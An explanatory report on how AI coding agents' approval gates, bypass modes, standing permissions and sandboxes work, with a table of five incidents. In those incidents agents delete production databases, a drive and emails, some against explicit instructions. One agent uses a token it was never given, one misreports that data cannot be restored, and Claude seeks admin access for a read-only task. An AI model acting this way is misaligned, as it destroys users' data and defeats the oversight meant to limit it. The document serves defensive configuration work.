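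By late November, current versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan when a person used the terminal or VS Code. Users who had set a different default kept it. Organizations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still started in manual mode.

The October change extends the reviewer to people who may never run a shell command. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the data it published in August come only from Claude Code. They don't show how well the reviewer handles an email to a supplier, where the danger may depend on a business relationship it has no information about. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails because he doesn't want Claude to contact people on his behalf. The purchasing office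 could reasonably do the same and let the reviewer handle the rest.

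## What happens when approval is switched off or granted in advance

Permission prompts can disappear in at least five ways, and each leaves different checks in place. An automated reviewer can handle them in the user's place. Users also switch the gate off or approve calls long before the agent proposes them.

| Why no prompt appears | What the permission covers | What can still stop a call |
|---|---|---|
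| Bypass mode | Nearly every call in the session | Refusal rules, some rules to ask, hooks and a few built-in checks |
| Broad allow rule | Any call that fits a wide pattern | Refusal rules and, in some hosts, rules to ask |
| "Don't ask again" | Similar calls, often in later sessions too | The same as for a broad allow rule |
| Nobody present | Whatever the rules and the mode already allow | In a strict mode, the host refuses everything else |
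| Installation treated as consent | Every call to a server, or every call by an agent | The user's own settings, if the host gives them priority |

### Bypass mode

Claude Code's bypass mode runs almost every call without a prompt or review. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules that deny a call still block it, and rules that explicitly require asking still trigger a prompt. Claude Code also still asks before using tools that an organization has marked for approval, and before running commands that would delete a critical path, such as the user's home folder or the root of a drive. Hooks still run and can block a call, according to *SDK Permissions*, an older Anthropic guide for developers.

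An allow list does not restrict tools in bypass mode. Anthropic warns that a developer who allows only the file-reading tool and then turns on bypass mode has still approved the shell, because the mode approves every tool not on the list. To block a tool, the developer has to put it on a separate list of disallowed tools.

If nobody answers the prompt for a critical deletion within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses such commands immediately. But the check covers only particular deletion commands and can miss some of those. Recent versions also let users turn this prompt off in bypass mode.

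Bypass mode weakens plan mode too. In plan mode, the agent researches a task and proposes changes, and Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. In a terminal session where bypass mode is merely available, Claude Code only instructs the model not to edit. If the model tries anyway, the edit goes through without a prompt.

Docker's agents have a similar setting called autonomous mode. Docker's *Permissions* says that refusal rules, two kinds of mandatory hook and any rules to ask that the user set during the session still apply in this mode. Rules to ask in the agent's configuration file no longer apply, because Docker treats them as advice from the agent's author. Suppose the purchasing office's IT department has written "ask before sending mail" into that file. A clerk can switch to autonomous mode by pressing one key at any approval prompt, and the assistant can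 then send mail without asking. In Claude Code, an explicit rule to ask would still produce a prompt.

A limit that has to hold when the mode changes should be a refusal rule. In Claude Code, refusing a whole tool works best, because that hides the tool from the model. A refusal rule for one shell command matches only the command's text, so it can miss a differently written command that runs the same program. An add-on the user has installed can also approve some calls that a refusal rule would block.

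### Standing permissions

Many Claude Code users have given the agent broad permission in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by hand. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad. The post also reports that 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for the shell, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

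The post doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that covers nearly anything. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of users had such a rule (0.48 × 49.5%), which is still a large share.

The other two figures are harder to interpret. The 62% combines people who turned off every prompt with people who turned off prompts only for a test command. The 25% counts sessions, so heavy users count more, and some of those sessions may have run in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable. Anthropic published these figures to make the case for auto mode.

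In auto mode, Claude Code checks allow rules before it consults the reviewer, so a call that matches an allow rule skips review. A rule that allows every Python command would let the agent run any program it can write in Python, including one that deletes or uploads files. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code therefore drops rules that cover the whole shell, an interpreter or subagent launches, and restores them when the user leaves.

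Switching from auto mode to manual mode can therefore remove a check. A user might switch to supervise the agent more closely, but an old rule allowing Python commands would apply again, and those commands would run without a prompt or a review.

Broad rules can also bypass the approval function that a developer supplies in Anthropic's kit because, according to Anthropic, calls approved at an earlier step never reach it. If the purchasing office's developers used that function to check email recipients, an allow rule for the mail tool would bypass the check, and the function would give no warning.

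"Don't ask again" usually creates a narrower rule. In an example from Anthropic, a user who approves the command "npm test" can also stop future prompts for "npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any further text. Claude Code offers this option only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. It saves a rule for a shell command permanently and applies it to later sessions anywhere in the same project, but an approval for file edits ends with the session.

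Some rules that look narrow are very broad. If a rule names a program that runs other programs and ends in an asterisk, it allows any command given to that program, including one that deletes the project. Permissions also accumulate. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" widens what an agent may do, while products have no systematic way to narrow it again. A permission that a clerk gave in a hurry will still apply months later unless someone remembers to remove it.

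### Runs with nobody present

When nobody is there to approve a tool call, the host has to either allow or refuse it. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode refuses every call that would otherwise prompt for approval, but still runs ordinary reads inside the project and calls that someone approved beforehand. When nobody is present, even bypass mode refuses the few calls that still need approval.

Docker offers a "restricted" mode for such runs. Docker's software first labels each call as safe, destructive or unknown, based on the command or the tool's annotations. If no rule covers the call, the mode determines how the call is handled.

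| Docker mode | Safe | Unknown | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Balanced | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| Restricted | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Autonomous | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Restricted mode is only as reliable as the labels on the tools, because even a tool like read_secret counts as "safe" if it is annotated as read-only. Docker describes the mode as an extra defense and recommends a sandbox for real isolation.

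### Installation treated as consent

When a host trusts every installed MCP server, installing one approves calls nobody has seen yet. Docker's system allows something similar for whole agents, because the author of an agent's configuration can make autonomous mode the default, and a user may download that configuration from a web address or a public registry. Unless the user has chosen a mode, a new session then runs calls without prompting, except any that a rule or hook stops. The user's choice always overrides the author's, so setting a stricter default once protects against this.

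Claude Code ignores a bypass-mode setting in a project's own settings files, so downloading a stranger's project doesn't turn off approval prompts that way. Teams can still share allow rules through a project's files, so a developer may be working under permissions that a colleague granted.

Software that can change an agent's settings can remove the agent's consent gate, so an organization should keep those settings where neither the agent nor anything it runs can write to them. In Claude Code, administrators can do this with managed settings, which users can't override and which can block bypass mode for everyone. Protecting the settings matters most in bypass mode, because the agent can then edit its own configuration files without a prompt.

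### Five incidents

A missing approval was only part of the problem in five well-known cases from 2025 and 2026 in which agents destroyed data. Press reports of such incidents often suggest that a person should have approved the action.

Replit's agent erased a live database in July 2025, although its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it not to proceed without human approval, according to Fortune (2025). Nothing outside the model enforced that instruction, and the agent's credential worked on live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced an automatic separation of development and live databases. Replit now connects the agent to the development database, and for most apps the agent can view live data only through a read-only copy.

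The agent wrongly claimed that the data couldn't be restored. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, from the software community that Lemkin founded, attributes the error to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups, although many reports said the agent lied.

In November 2025, a Greek photographer asked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to help him build a program for sorting pictures. He had turned on Turbo mode, which runs commands without asking. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that the agent tried to clear a project's cache and instead deleted everything on his D: drive, bypassing the Recycle Bin. He had copies of most of the files on another drive. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) lists the deletion as reported by the user, and Google told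 The Register only that it was investigating.

The Amazon case is the most disputed. In 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused an outage the previous December. According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, company sources said that engineers let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that it chose to delete and recreate an environment. In its published reply, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool, and called the report of a second outage "entirely false".

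These accounts are partly compatible, since an engineer could have given Kiro too much access and also let it work unsupervised. According to Particle's *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*, Amazon says that Kiro requests authorization by default and that the permissions involved were broader than expected. Amazon has since required peer review for production access, which adds a human check outside the agent.

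On April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Crane, the company's founder, wrote that a single request to its cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and its backups within nine seconds. The backups were in the same storage volume. The agent had been working in a test environment and ran into a credential problem. According to a post on Bubbles, it then found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it could also delete stored data, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation.

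Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company eventually got its data back, but advises caution because some of the details come from the agent's own explanation. Li and colleagues write that no approval prompt appeared, although the agent's instructions prohibited destructive operations. The lack of a prompt doesn't establish whether someone had switched approval off or an earlier permission covered the call.

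Li and colleagues also mention an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, that deleted a researcher's emails despite explicit instructions not to.

| Incident | Approval | Access | Instruction not to do it | Disputed or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No check held the command | Too broad | Yes, and it was the only limit | Why the agent said a restore was impossible |
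| Antigravity, November 2025 | Off | The whole drive | None known | The account comes from the user |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Disputed | Too broad, according to Amazon | None known | Whether anyone supervised the agent, and whether there was a second outage |
| Cursor, April 2026 | No prompt, for unknown reasons | Too broad | Yes | Details from the agent's own explanation |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Not established | Enough to delete mail | Yes | How the agent was set up |

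The Antigravity case is the only one in which the user had clearly turned approval off. Excessive access was more common, and three of the agents acted against instructions. An approval prompt might have prevented some of these deletions, but people often approve dangerous commands, especially after approving many harmless ones. The Antigravity user knew only a little code and would have had to notice that a routine cleanup command named the whole drive.

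Five incidents that made the news can't show how often such incidents happen, or how often a gate prevents them. Anthropic describes a case inside the company where auto mode stopped a deletion. In a long session, Claude tried to end processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of chips. Companies rarely publish such near misses, and Anthropic published this one in a post promoting auto mode.

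### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes a gate gets no decision because the user is away or the reviewer doesn't respond. The gate fails open if the host then runs the call, and fails closed if the host refuses it.

Claude Code mostly fails closed. It refuses a call when the reviewer returns no verdict, and it can end the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without one. If auto mode isn't available, the session starts in manual mode. One exception occurs when nobody is present, as in an overnight run. Auto mode then skips its usual prompt before the first read outside the project and allows the read, unless a separate setting blocks such reads.

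A sandbox can fail open as well. By default, Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule or bypass mode can approve the retry without a prompt. Anyone who relies on the built-in sandbox to make bypass mode safe should turn on the strict setting, which removes the retry.

Which way a gate should fail depends on the likely loss. Let q be the chance that an undecided call is harmful, L the loss if a harmful call runs, and B the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing costs less on average when

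qL > (1 − q)B, or q > B / (L + B).

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that refusing a harmless call delays a job and costs $50, while allowing a harmful one destroys a database worth $100,000. The host should refuse whenever q, the probability that the call is harmful, is above about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If the office could repair the damage from a backup for $100, the threshold would rise to one in three. This difference is why a gate might reasonably fail open for edits to a draft and closed for changes to a live system.

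If an attacker can use hostile text to make the reviewer fail, the calls left undecided will be harmful more often than usual, and a gate that fails open will let them run.

If a gate that fails closed stops too much ordinary work, people may switch it off. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Wang and colleagues describe the same tradeoff between protection and convenience in whole products. Aider, a coding assistant without a sandbox, gets in the user's way very little but offers little protection, while Codex's isolated container is safer but more obstructive.

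### When unattended running is defensible

An office that can list the calls a job needs doesn't have to use bypass mode. For automated software tests, for example, Anthropic suggests dontAsk mode with an exact list of permitted tools. If a missing permission stops the job, someone can add it the next morning.

Anthropic requires a container, a virtual machine or its own sandbox software for a fully unattended run in bypass mode. Isolation that limited the agent to the project folder would probably have saved the photographer's drive. Isolation might not have helped PocketOS, because the deletion took place on Railway's servers and an isolated agent with network access could have sent the same request.

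Narrow credentials matter more in that situation. The agent's credential should cover only the task, and the agent shouldn't be able to access any others. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it for the job. The agent also shouldn't be able to grant itself more access. In another case Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

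Unattended work is also safer when a person can reject the result before it takes effect. Nuro's research agents run overnight in auto mode and propose code changes for engineers to review in the morning. Adobe uses a similar arrangement for pricing and promotional pages in more than 90 countries. Nuro's engineers judge a finished change instead of dozens of separate commands. This review works only if they read the change, and it covers only effects that can wait until morning.

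Backups need to be stored where the agent can't delete them. PocketOS's most convenient copies were lost with the database, while the photographer's survived because they were on another drive. Someone should also test a restore before the agent starts work.

None of these measures can undo the leak of a price list, for example. Bypass mode offers no protection against planted instructions, and when an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to notice that it has strayed from its task. An unattended agent that reads both private data and text from strangers therefore also needs strict limits on where it can send anything.

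The purchasing office could justify letting the assistant compare supplier prices overnight without approving each call. The assistant would work in a container on copies of the price lists, with a read-only credential for the ordering system and network access only to that system. It would have no mail tool and would save its draft replies in a folder. If a supplier's file contained a planted instruction, the comparison might be wrong and a draft might contain something it shouldn't, but nothing would leave the office until a clerk had read it.
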